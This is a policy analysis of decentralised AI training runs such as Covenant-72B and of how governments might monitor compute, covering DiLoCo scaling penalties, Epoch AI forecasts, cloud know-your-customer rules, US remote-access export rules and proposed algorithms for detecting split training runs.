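Bittensor may be less decentralised than it appears. Covenant AI later left the network. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* ("serious allegations against Bittensor") reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of having far more control than the public image suggested. Dare also complained that payments to Covenant's projects had been suspended. BTC-ECHO found no independent confirmation of the allegations. If they are accurate, somebody was able to cut off a project's income, and a regulator could order that person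 to do the same.

An order has much less effect once training is over. Covenant AI released the final weights and several intermediate versions under an open licence, and nobody can recall the copies. Kryś and colleagues point out that running an open model for many users still takes specialised chips, usually in large data centres, where governments can intervene. They worry more about networks that would also run the finished model on scattered machines.

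Long, who works at Pluralis Research, calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the main risk of the approach his company is developing. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but a network keeps a model running as long as enough machines stay online. Owners who withdrew their machines would also lose income. Long suggests that in an emergency outsiders could derail a dangerous training run by paying to join it and submitting bad updates. Better checks on the peers' work would make an open run more reliable, but they would also prevent this kind of intervention. Covenant-72B's software already limited the influence of unusually large updates.

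### The case for decentralised training

Supporters of these projects object to the concentration of computing power on which compute governance depends. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents decentralised training as a direct challenge to this concentration, because it would let networks of smaller actors train capable models. Long expects a few companies to control the most capable models, because free releases cannot recover the cost of training. If most pupils learn from AI tutors built on a few models, for example, the owners will shape how a generation sees the world. Smaller countries would have to use systems whose values and rules they had no part in choosing. A shared network would let them contribute chips in return for part ownership and a say in the design, and everyone would know what data the model had learned from.

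Long thinks payment could gather enough machines to make this possible. He estimates that Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, against 0.24 gigawatts for the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Mining shows that payment can attract a huge amount of hardware, but mining machines don't do floating-point operations and don't have to exchange gigabytes of updates. Covenant-72B's peers were also paid. An average of 24.4 were active, with eight chips each, for a total of about 195 chips.

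Another argument for decentralised training is that it could use private data. Kryś and colleagues mention conversations, security camera recordings and data from cars, which owners are reluctant to hand to an AI company. The data could stay where it is while only updates leave. Countries could also cooperate on a model without sending their citizens' data abroad. Covenant-72B did not test this, because all its peers used text that the team had prepared and put in shared storage. Gauntlet would be hard to combine with private data, since a validator needs a peer's training text to check that the peer used it.

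The run achieved part of the wider access that supporters hope for. It needed no one's permission and produced a model that anyone may use, but a participant still needed eight of the most expensive chips on the market, and a small team made the important decisions. Long's proposal would spread ownership further, but it depends on a network in which nobody can ever extract the full weights, and he leaves the technical details of preventing extraction to later work.

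Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall. They suggest comparing the risks it adds with existing risks. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and society has time to build defences.

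## The gap between internet-trained models and the frontier

Internet-trained models are still well behind the frontier. Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on this lag continuing.

In a December 2025 survey of over 100 papers on decentralised training, Epoch AI found that the largest internet-trained models had used between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 operations, about 1,000 times less than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier runs grew about 5-fold a year. At those rates the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year, and Epoch AI calculates that it would close in mid-2031.

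### Larger models, but not larger runs

Covenant-72B's 4.8×10^23 operations fall within the survey's range. The top of that range is probably Nous Research's Consilience 40B, which Lidin and colleagues describe as an ongoing run that only approved participants could join. Nous Research announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it will now train several new models in parallel, so its next runs may not be larger.

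Cruz later claimed in *Orion-100B* that a 100-billion-parameter model was the largest pre-training run over the open internet. His company, Macrocosmos, split the model among single GPUs in five American data centres and stopped training after about two days to save money. *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which was trained over 40 days on 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs. These runs used little computation by the 6ND estimate, which counts six operations per parameter for each training token. The last column compares them with Grok 4, which took about 5×10^26 operations to train.

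| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | How many times more Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | 8,300 |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6×10^22 | 19,000 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6×10^20 | 760,000 |

The table omits 0G Labs' claimed 107-billion-parameter model because the company's press release gives no token count or compute total. Clark (2025) described the same work in *Import AI 418* as a way to "de-risk" training at that scale, which is a more modest claim than having trained a finished model.

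Epoch AI also compared hardware speeds. It estimated that the largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, ran at 9×10^17 operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre at 3×10^20. Covenant-72B's results suggest a wider gap. If its training took 91 days, the network averaged 6×10^16 operations per second, which is a fifteenth of Epoch AI's estimate and about 5,000 times slower than the data centre. Epoch AI's estimate may reflect the chips' theoretical maximum speed.

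### Bandwidth

Slow connections, lost efficiency and a shortage of chips could each keep decentralised runs small. Epoch AI is optimistic about the connections. Sending only a quarter as many numbers as INTELLECT-1 did, at 4 bits each instead of 8, would cut that run's traffic eightfold, so the same connections could support a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model's size, so the computation would grow 64-fold.

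Overlapping communication with training would allow a further increase. INTELLECT-1's nodes trained for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7. A model n times larger takes n times as long to synchronise. Epoch AI estimates that it also shortens the training between synchronisations by a factor of n^0.7, because the developer would use a larger cluster. Training can hide the communication completely as long as:

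7 × n ≤ 38 ÷ n^0.7

This holds up to n ≈ 2.7. Epoch AI cautiously assumes a model twice as large and four times the computation. Together with the 64-fold increase, that would raise INTELLECT-1's 6×10^22 operations to about 1.5×10^25, above the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

Covenant-72B partly confirms this reasoning. Its peers sent smaller updates than INTELLECT-1's nodes, even though the model was seven times as large, but the computation grew only eightfold because the amount of text hardly increased. The connections could handle the larger model, but training it on seven times as much text would have taken seven times as many chips or seven times as long.

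Covenant-72B was far from the frontier, and the peers that trained it used expensive data-centre chips, so it doesn't refute the doubts about ordinary computers that Ege Erdil expressed in *Transformer*.

### The cost of adding replicas

DiLoCo also becomes less efficient as the number of replicas grows. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* by deriving scaling laws, formulas that predict the results of larger training runs from those of small ones. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on one, two, four and eight replicas. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the replicas synchronised every 30 steps.

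With eight replicas, the smallest model's loss was 3.9% higher than with ordinary data parallelism, but the largest model's was 1.1% higher. With two replicas, the largest model did slightly better than with ordinary data parallelism. The researchers then trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters on up to four replicas. With four, the loss was 0.18% higher for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.29% higher for the 10-billion-parameter model. The penalty stayed small but no longer shrank steadily as models grew.

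One of their formulas gives the loss L for a model with N parameters and M replicas:

L ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

To express the penalty as computation, a monitor can work out how much larger the model must be to cancel the increase in loss. N has to grow by a factor of M^(0.0116 ÷ 0.0985), or M^0.118. Because the text grows in proportion to the model, the computation grows with the square of N:

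Extra computation factor ≈ M^0.236

For eight replicas this gives 1.6. Epoch AI uses 1.5, and its figure for 10,000 replicas follows if every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the computation by another 1.5. Going from one replica to 10,000 takes 4.43 eightfold increases:

1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

A decentralised run with 10,000 replicas would therefore need six times the computation of a centralised run to perform equally well. Small changes to the starting figure change this estimate considerably. The formula's own exponent gives a factor of 8.8. For the 2.4-billion-parameter model, going from one replica to eight was equivalent to needing 1.34 times the computation, which extrapolates to a factor of only 3.7 at 10,000 replicas.

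Epoch AI's extrapolation, which it calls naive, extends to 1,250 times the largest number of replicas tested. The evidence covers three doublings, from one replica to eight, and the extrapolation adds ten more. Charles and colleagues' formula for the best batch size, the amount of text processed in each step, implies that 1,250 times as many replicas should share a batch only 11 times as large. Each replica would then receive less than a hundredth as much text per step, and their experiments do not show whether training would still work under those conditions.

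Other evidence suggests a higher penalty. In Sarfi and colleagues' tests of SparseLoCo, loss rose by 3.6% when the number of replicas increased from 8 to 32, while the formula above predicts 1.6%. Their method also compressed the updates and synchronised less often, so the comparison is only a rough check.

But a network of 10,000 machines doesn't need 10,000 replicas. Orion-100B split each replica across 16 machines. At that ratio, 10,000 machines would form 625 replicas, for which the survey's rule gives a penalty of 3.5. However, Cruz reports that these scattered machines trained at about 65% of the speed of equivalent machines in a data centre. That would raise the overall penalty, measured in chip-hours, to about 5.4, not much better than 6.

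These penalties matter for compute thresholds because the law counts operations regardless of how efficiently the developer uses them. With a sixfold penalty, a decentralised run of 10^25 operations would produce a model about as capable as a conventional run of 1.7×10^24. A monitor that correctly added up all the fragments could therefore still overestimate the model's capabilities.

### Assembling enough chips

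Epoch AI thinks the hardest problem for decentralised developers will be getting enough chips. It estimates that the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI computing capacity in late 2025, while the largest data centres each held about 300,000. Many of the chips outside those data centres may be idle for long periods, but their owners would have to make them available to a shared network.

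The survey bases its forecast of how much hardware a network could attract on two comparable earlier projects. One is Folding@home, at about 2×10^25 operations in 100 days. The other is Bitcoin, whose mining equipment and buildings are worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a one-gigawatt AI data centre and a training run of 3×10^27 operations. Bitcoin shows how much money a network could attract, but the members of a training network would still have to buy AI chips.

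From these cases, Epoch AI forecasts that the largest networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 and, with longer training periods, could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much computation. The factor of 30 makes sense only from a low starting point, because Folding@home's peak was 40 times the speed that Covenant-72B's training achieved but less than three times the survey's own estimate for Templar.

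According to the same forecast, the current growth rate could last three to six years, which is hard to reconcile with 20-fold growth per year. At that rate, a 50-fold increase would take 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase 2.8 years. For growth to last three to six years, it would have to slow to about fourfold per year, less than the frontier's rate.

The survey's main conclusion, that decentralised runs won't catch up this decade, holds under either growth rate. If decentralised runs grew 20-fold a year, they would reach the top of the range, 3×10^27 operations, after 2.8 years. Frontier runs growing fivefold a year would by then use about 5×10^28 operations, still 16 times as much.

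According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), the part of Bittensor that trained Covenant-72B plans to train a trillion-parameter model next. If the model used all its parameters for every token and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, training would require 1.2×10^26 operations, which would take more than 60 years at Covenant-72B's average speed. The project will need far more chips or a model that uses only a small share of its parameters for each token.

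Internet-trained models are much closer to fixed legal thresholds than to the frontier. A decentralised run could reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold about a year after Covenant-72B if the compute used in such runs keeps growing 20-fold a year, or a little over two years after it if growth is fourfold. Rules that regulators enforce through large data centres could therefore miss a model they are meant to cover long before internet training reaches the frontier.

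### Training across one company's data centres

Large companies can afford their own data centres, so they have little reason to train on strangers' machines, even when one site lacks the power for a whole run and they have to split it. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

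Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run shows how far a company could scale distributed training. The 23 power-plant sites would each draw on 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together they could perform 5×10^28 operations in 100 days, about 100 times as many as Grok 4's training used. The sites would synchronise at every training step instead of using DiLoCo. Each step would take about 4.8 seconds, and Epoch AI wanted synchronisation to add no more than 5%, or about a quarter of a second.

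A signal would travel round the 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre in 0.024 seconds. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, so its gradient at 16 bits per number comes to 1.15×10^15 bits. Over links that carry 6×10^15 bits per second, synchronisation would take:

1.15×10^15 ÷ 6×10^15 + 0.024 ≈ 0.22 seconds

Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

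Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power. Linked sites have more points of failure and need permits in several places, and a future training method might need faster connections than those between linked sites. But power companies often hesitate to supply several gigawatts to one customer, and requests for more than 200 megawatts can take over 55 months. Companies will probably use single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and linked sites for training runs above 10 gigawatts.

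If computation is proportional to power, the smallest site in such a run would perform 3% of the total, or 1.5×10^27 operations. That is 15 times California's threshold and 150 times the EU's. A monitor that knew this site had trained one model throughout could establish that the run had crossed both thresholds without finding the other 22 sites.

Linking the sites would be easier too, because they would have a common owner that bought the chips, signed the power contracts and applied for permission to lay the fibre. The owner may not be the developer, though. OpenAI and Anthropic have historically relied on larger partners to build their data centres, so the monitor might also need the contracts that give a developer use of a site. To tell whether the sites trained one model or several, the monitor would need the developer's records of which jobs ran where.

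### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google has developed a method that would let a company link its sites without special cables. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, let each replica work at its own pace and synchronise through a central program called the syncer:

1. Each replica trains on its own text and reports its progress after every step, including how many tokens it has processed.
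2. The syncer collects one of 24 blocks of weights at a time. It needs only one replica to continue, but waits briefly for others if it has time.
3. It combines the replicas' versions of the block, giving more influence to replicas that have processed more text, and updates the shared weights.
4. It sends the new block back, and each replica uses it to replace its own version.

If a replica fails, the others keep training. When it returns, it can copy the current weights from another replica.

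In a simulated network of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, a chip failed about every 26 seconds. Ordinary data parallelism with software that adapts to failures achieved only 58% of the useful work possible without failures, while Decoupled DiLoCo with eight replicas achieved 88%. In real training under matching conditions, a 5-billion-parameter model scored about the same on text tests with either method. The largest model in the comparisons had 9 billion parameters, so performance at frontier scale remains unproven.

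Decoupled DiLoCo can also combine fast and slow chips. Replicas on two generations of Google's chips never sat idle, yet they matched the results of a version in which every replica waited for the slowest. Without the syncer's brief wait, the average text score fell from 55.3 to 51.4.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Heim and Pilz expected large new fibre links to help reveal a run across smaller sites, but with this method, existing connections between data centres might be enough for such a run.

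Sites can also join for only part of the run. One experiment started with four replicas and repeatedly added up to twelve more, to imitate computing capacity that becomes free at night. Training took 38% less time with no increase in total computation. A company that used its data centres this way might use the same chips to serve customers by day and train a model at night. A monitor that classified a site from a single inspection could therefore be wrong a few hours later. If the chips were of different types, multiplying chip-hours by one standard speed would also give an inaccurate estimate of total computation.

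An inspector could solve both problems with the company's records. The syncer receives token counts from every replica, so an inspector with complete logs could multiply each count by 6N and add the results. This would attribute the whole run correctly even if sites joined and left every day, but only if the company kept the logs and handed them over unaltered.

### What would change the forecast

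The survey's forecast depends most on how many chips people contribute, and cheaper participation could increase that number. Cruz estimates that a Covenant-72B peer costs about $50 an hour to rent, while a single machine in Orion-100B costs as little as $1.25. But Macrocosmos chose identical chips for that run and has not yet shown that the system can train a model of this size on mixed hardware from strangers. Adapting Decoupled DiLoCo for open networks could help with the mixed hardware. Google designed its version for trusted replicas, so an open network would also need something like Gauntlet to check the work.

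A government or wealthy company could also pay for the roughly 60,000 H100s needed for a run of 10^26 operations. But it could probably build a data centre to house them, and would choose a scattered network only if it valued open participation or wanted to avoid attention.

The forecast would also be weaker if developers changed how they use computation. Epoch AI expects much of the computing power in a 10-gigawatt cluster to go to synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which Prime Intellect has already spread across independently owned machines. If most frontier computation moves to such work, the penalty for adding replicas will matter less, and the size of the largest pre-training run will be a poor guide to what decentralised networks can do.

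The gap would also close sooner if frontier training compute grew more slowly. If it only doubled each year while the compute used in decentralised runs kept growing 20-fold a year, a 1,000-fold gap would close in three years.

At the survey's growth rate, the largest decentralised run would use about 1.2×10^25 operations by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used only 4% of that, and Pluralis-8B, which came later, used about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's computation.

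## Linking jobs across cloud accounts

AI developers often rent their chips from cloud providers, which record who rented what and for how long. If a developer uses several accounts or providers, this record is split among them, and each part may be too small to draw attention. Policy researchers call it compute structuring when a developer deliberately splits a run this way so that no single job triggers a rule that the whole run would.

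Banks face a similar problem. US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how some customers responded by dividing large sums between accounts or days. Bank investigators link the parts mainly by finding out who is behind the accounts. A compute monitor can do the same, and can also check whether the accounts' machines exchange data.

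### What providers record about a job

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of others to find out which data they hold.

| Data | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly, if at all |
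| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing data is the hardest to falsify, and it gives a good upper limit on the computation in each account. But to add up computation across accounts, a monitor needs to know which accounts belong to the same customer, and a customer's identity is much easier to fake.

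### What identity checks would add

Know-your-customer rules would require providers to establish who is really renting their chips. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, a provider would obtain proof that a corporate customer exists, along with the names of its directors and beneficial owners (anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it). The customer would state what it wanted the chips for, and the provider would check anyone the customer sublet them to.

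These checks would apply only above a compute threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at about the amount used to train GPT-4. Providers can't always know in advance how much compute a customer will use, so the proposal includes warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a company uses 6×10^25 with each of two providers. Each provider would receive only the 50% warning. Unless they shared usage data, neither would learn that the company's total was 1.2×10^26.

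The banking precedent is only partly encouraging. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to many more reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that it cost American financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022. A scheme for compute would cover far fewer customers, but those customers would have more money to spend on hiding their identity. As Tim Fist, a policy researcher, argues in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, anyone who can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for false documents and shell companies.

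### US rules on renting computing power

Fist was writing about a customer identification rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in early 2024. It would require American cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, to make foreign resellers do the same, and to report within 15 days when a foreign customer trained a large model with potentially dangerous capabilities. The proposal mentioned models with at least tens of billions of parameters but set no compute threshold. It drew on a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers' use of cloud services and on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked.

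Congress has focused on access from China. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat cloud services as exports. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Noah Tan, 2026) gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that reportedly used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia.

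The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to license remote access and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

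BIS has meanwhile acted without the new law, through an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know the data centre provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers training a model on such a company's behalf.

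The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s.

Order 14110 covered clusters in a single data centre, but the new rule also applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. It is unclear whether this would include two clouds that train the same model but each manage their own machines and only exchange training updates every half hour.

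Under the rule, BIS also expects suppliers to obtain records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers and their owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the matter before going ahead. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) warns that these checks will be difficult where customers share machines, jobs move between sites or an intermediary rents the capacity.

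The rule's legal basis is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover computing services, and that it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now says these rentals have been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

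Even if the rule survives, it measures only computing capacity. At full speed, 750 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule can alert a monitor to a large customer, but it can't show whether that customer is training one model, ten models or none.

### Five assumptions about cloud providers

Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a way to find out in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. Their method rests on five assumptions:

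1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
2. Providers can measure the important properties of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers may report large jobs, and the customers behind them, to each other or to a central regulator.
5. Developers want to finish a new model within a reasonable time.

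The second and third assumptions are fairly safe, apart from false identities. The fourth describes a system that mostly doesn't exist. Seferis and Fist think it would be technically easy to build because providers already have the data. They think the main obstacle is getting governments to cooperate.

The first assumption is weaker than it looks because it concerns providers that can host a whole frontier run, and a fragment needs much less computing capacity. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Most don't hold AI chips, and American technology companies own the majority, but a reporting system that covered only the ten largest providers could still miss some fragments.

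Seferis and Fist use the fifth assumption to decide what counts as success. Developers typically train for about 100 days, and they allow for up to 18 months. If monitoring forces an evasive developer to take three years or more, Seferis and Fist consider the outcome "effectively safe", because the state of the art will have moved on. This standard is reasonable if the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities under control, but it is less helpful to a regulator with a fixed compute threshold, since a model that crosses 10^26 operations after four years triggers the same legal duties as one that crosses it in 100 days.

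### How the two algorithms work

Seferis and Fist distinguish three forms of compute structuring. A developer can split a run into sequential jobs, each of which continues from the weights the last one produced. It can also run parallel jobs that train copies of the model and exchange updates, or disguise a training job as another kind of work.

The first algorithm classifies each job:

1. If the customer declares that the job is training, the provider accepts this.
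2. Otherwise, the provider compares three measurements with thresholds: the job's total operations (C), its operations per second (R) and the bandwidth between its machines (B).
3. If the job reaches all three thresholds, the provider labels it "training". If it reaches only one or two, the label is "potentially training", and if it reaches none, "non-training".

For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10^24 in this first step, so that the provider also catches jobs that are only part of a run. They set R low enough that a developer working below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. For 10^26 operations, R is about 10^18 operations per second, the peak speed of roughly 1,000 H100s. The new BIS rule applies at a similar level.

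They argue that customers can't defeat this test by disguising a job, because they can add activity but can't remove the computation that training needs. The argument is sound for C and R, which a provider can calculate from its billing records. It is less convincing for B, because newer training methods reduce the traffic that training needs. But a job has to reach only one of the thresholds to attract attention, so a low B would not be enough to hide it.

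The second algorithm looks for jobs that may belong together:

1. The provider collects all of one customer's potential training jobs in a given period.
2. It adds up jobs that run one after another. If their total reaches the legal threshold or their combined speed reaches R, it flags the customer for inspection.
3. It adds up jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than D bytes of data, and applies the same two tests.
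4. It combines both kinds of job and tests them again.

The provider does not check whether sequential jobs exchange data. This is reasonable because such jobs need to pass on the weights only once, which leaves little evidence of a link. But it means that a customer who trains five unrelated models one after another, using 2×10^25 operations for each, would reach 10^26 and have to explain itself.

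As written, the algorithm takes a list of jobs that are running or scheduled. A provider would have to add completed jobs to this list, or the finished parts of a sequence would drop out of the sum. It would also need to keep the records for years, since European law counts all the compute that goes into a model over its lifetime.

### Two jobs of 6×10^25 operations

Suppose one customer runs two jobs of 6×10^25 operations each, and the legal threshold is 10^26. Each job is far above 10^24, so the first algorithm labels both as potential training. The second algorithm then compares these totals with the threshold:

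| Arrangement | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 1.2×10^26 | Flagged |
| At the same time, exchanging more than D | 1.2×10^26 | Flagged |
| At the same time, exchanging less than D | 6×10^25 each | Not flagged on the total |

In the last case the monitor treats the jobs as two separate models, each below the threshold. The second test, on speed, changes the result. If each job takes 100 days, its speed is:

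6×10^25 ÷ (100 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 7×10^18 operations per second

That is seven times R, so the provider would flag each job on its own, even if the two exchanged no data. To stay below R, each job would have to run for almost two years, longer than the 18 months that Seferis and Fist allow for.

In this system, the speed limit matters more than the traffic measurement. D is decisive only when a run consists of many slower jobs. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would need about a dozen such jobs running at once, and the monitor would have to link them all to find the run's total compute.

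### When the accounts have different owners

The algorithm examines one customer at a time. For the same two jobs in different hands, the monitor needs different evidence.

| Who rents the chips | What could link the jobs | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| One company, one provider | Customer records | Nothing new |
| One company, two providers | The company's legal identity | A shared identifier and reports from both providers |
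| Two companies with one owner | Ownership | Ownership checks by both providers |
| Two independent companies | Traffic, contracts | Traffic records from both ends, or help from one of the companies |

Identity checks are enough for the first three cases if the customers' documents are accurate. In the fourth, the providers could identify both companies correctly and still have no reason to add their jobs together. The algorithm as written would never compare those jobs, however much data they exchanged.

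A central regulator could solve this by comparing every flagged job with every other. A computer can easily compare the roughly 500,000 pairs among 1,000 jobs, but getting the traffic records is harder. A provider can record that a job sends data to an address in a rival's cloud, but only the rival knows which customer was using that address at the time. If the jobs exchange data through a storage company, as Covenant-72B's peers did, the regulator also needs that company's records.

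A fragment may also be too small for the provider to classify as training. Covenant-72B's peers contributed about 3×10^22 operations each on average and usually needed only one machine. Such a job would fall below all three thresholds, so the provider would label it "non-training" and the second algorithm would exclude it. This would not matter under a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations, because the whole run used less than 10^24. But if a model trained over the internet reached the EU's threshold of 10^25, its fragments could be missed at this first step. A monitor could recover some of them by adding up each customer's chip-hours before discarding small jobs, but this would not help if the peers were independent of one another.

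### How low D has to be

Seferis and Fist don't give a value for D. They suggest multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe. Covenant-72B is much smaller than a frontier model, but its figures show how much depends on the size of that reduction. A full update at 32 bits per number would be 291 gigabytes, and the run had 6,190 rounds of 30 steps:

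291 gigabytes × 6,190 × 30 ≈ 54 petabytes

Each replica in the Covenant-72B run would have sent roughly 54,000 terabytes if it had synchronised at every step. Seferis and Fist base their assessment on early DiLoCo experiments that cut traffic 500-fold, which would reduce this to 108 terabytes. A peer that took part in every round actually uploaded about 12 terabytes of compressed updates.

| Reduction | D | Average over 91 days | 500-fold cut (108 TB) | Covenant-72B (12 TB) |
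|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 540 TB | 550 megabits per second | Below D | Below D |
| 1,000 | 54 TB | 55 megabits per second | Above D | Below D |
| 10,000 | 5.4 TB | 5.5 megabits per second | Above D | Above D |

"A few orders of magnitude" could mean any of these rows. Seferis and Fist expect a frontier run to produce plenty of detectable traffic even after a thousandfold cut, and larger models do send more data. But Covenant-72B had already cut its traffic by more than that, so a monitor would need to set D as in the last row to be reasonably confident of catching current methods.

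Lowering D means more innocent jobs exceed it. An average of 5.5 megabits per second is less than a tenth of the upload speed of a typical home connection. Two unrelated jobs could exceed that rate by copying a database, and a training job could exceed it by saving its weights at a second site. Timing alone would probably resolve few cases. Seferis and Fist think timing will help because replicas exchange data at regular intervals, but scheduled backups are also regular, and Streaming DiLoCo replaces a few large exchanges with many small ones.

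### Is detection likely feasible?

Seferis and Fist support the feasibility claim in their paper's title with an argument from assumptions. They did not run their algorithms on real or simulated jobs, so the rates of missed runs and false alarms are unmeasured. They say that the public datasets of cloud jobs are not representative of frontier training. Their evidence on low-communication training comes from models with up to 1 billion parameters, and Covenant-72B, a model 70 times as large, has since been trained with such a method.

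Seferis and Fist name one case in which their method would fail, which is when parallel jobs hardly need to communicate. For example, a developer could train experts separately and combine them into one model at the end. Researchers have claimed success with this on a small scale, but Seferis and Fist know of no test at the frontier. If it worked there, and each job could also be small, they think detection would become even harder. They recommend that governments follow the research closely and suggest that regulators may eventually need chips that can prove what they have computed.

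A simpler remedy for a single customer would be to add parallel jobs together without evidence that they are connected, as the algorithm already does with sequential ones. Heim and colleagues recommend treating a customer's total as an upper limit on the compute used for any one model, which requires no traffic measurement. The provider would raise more false alarms, but it would count separately trained experts together if they were in one company's accounts. It would then fail to combine only jobs that have no common owner or whose common owner the monitor can't identify.

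The claim therefore seems right for a large developer that rents under its own name, if its providers all report to one place. It is much less certain for a run spread among many small or unrelated customers, where the monitor has to rely on network traffic.

### Cloud providers and internet providers

Seferis and Fist can be hopeful because a cloud provider already knows which customer is responsible for a job, when the job began and how many chips it uses, and only has to find out where the data goes. An internet provider starts with the traffic of a very large number of customers and doesn't know which of the machines at either end are training models.

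Encryption hides the content of network traffic, and the data exchanged during INTELLECT-1's training would not have stood out at any one site. A system that relied on internet providers to detect training runs first would probably fail or raise too many alarms to investigate.

Internet providers' records could be more useful once a cloud provider has flagged a job. They could help identify the machines it communicates with, especially those outside any cloud. If a developer owns all its machines, network traffic may be the only evidence available to outsiders that links its sites.

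### False alarms, confidentiality and borders

Seferis and Fist accept that some harmless jobs will be inspected so that dangerous ones aren't missed, and they expect the burden to be modest because few companies can afford frontier training. But their speed limit applies to jobs using about 1,000 H100s or more, while a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would need about 13,000 even at full speed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, enough for over 15,000 simultaneous jobs of 1,000 H100s each. The real number would be far lower because most of those chips belong to much larger clusters. For the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, however, the same method would lower the limit to about 100 H100s. That would cover smaller jobs too, and the European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when it began enforcement.

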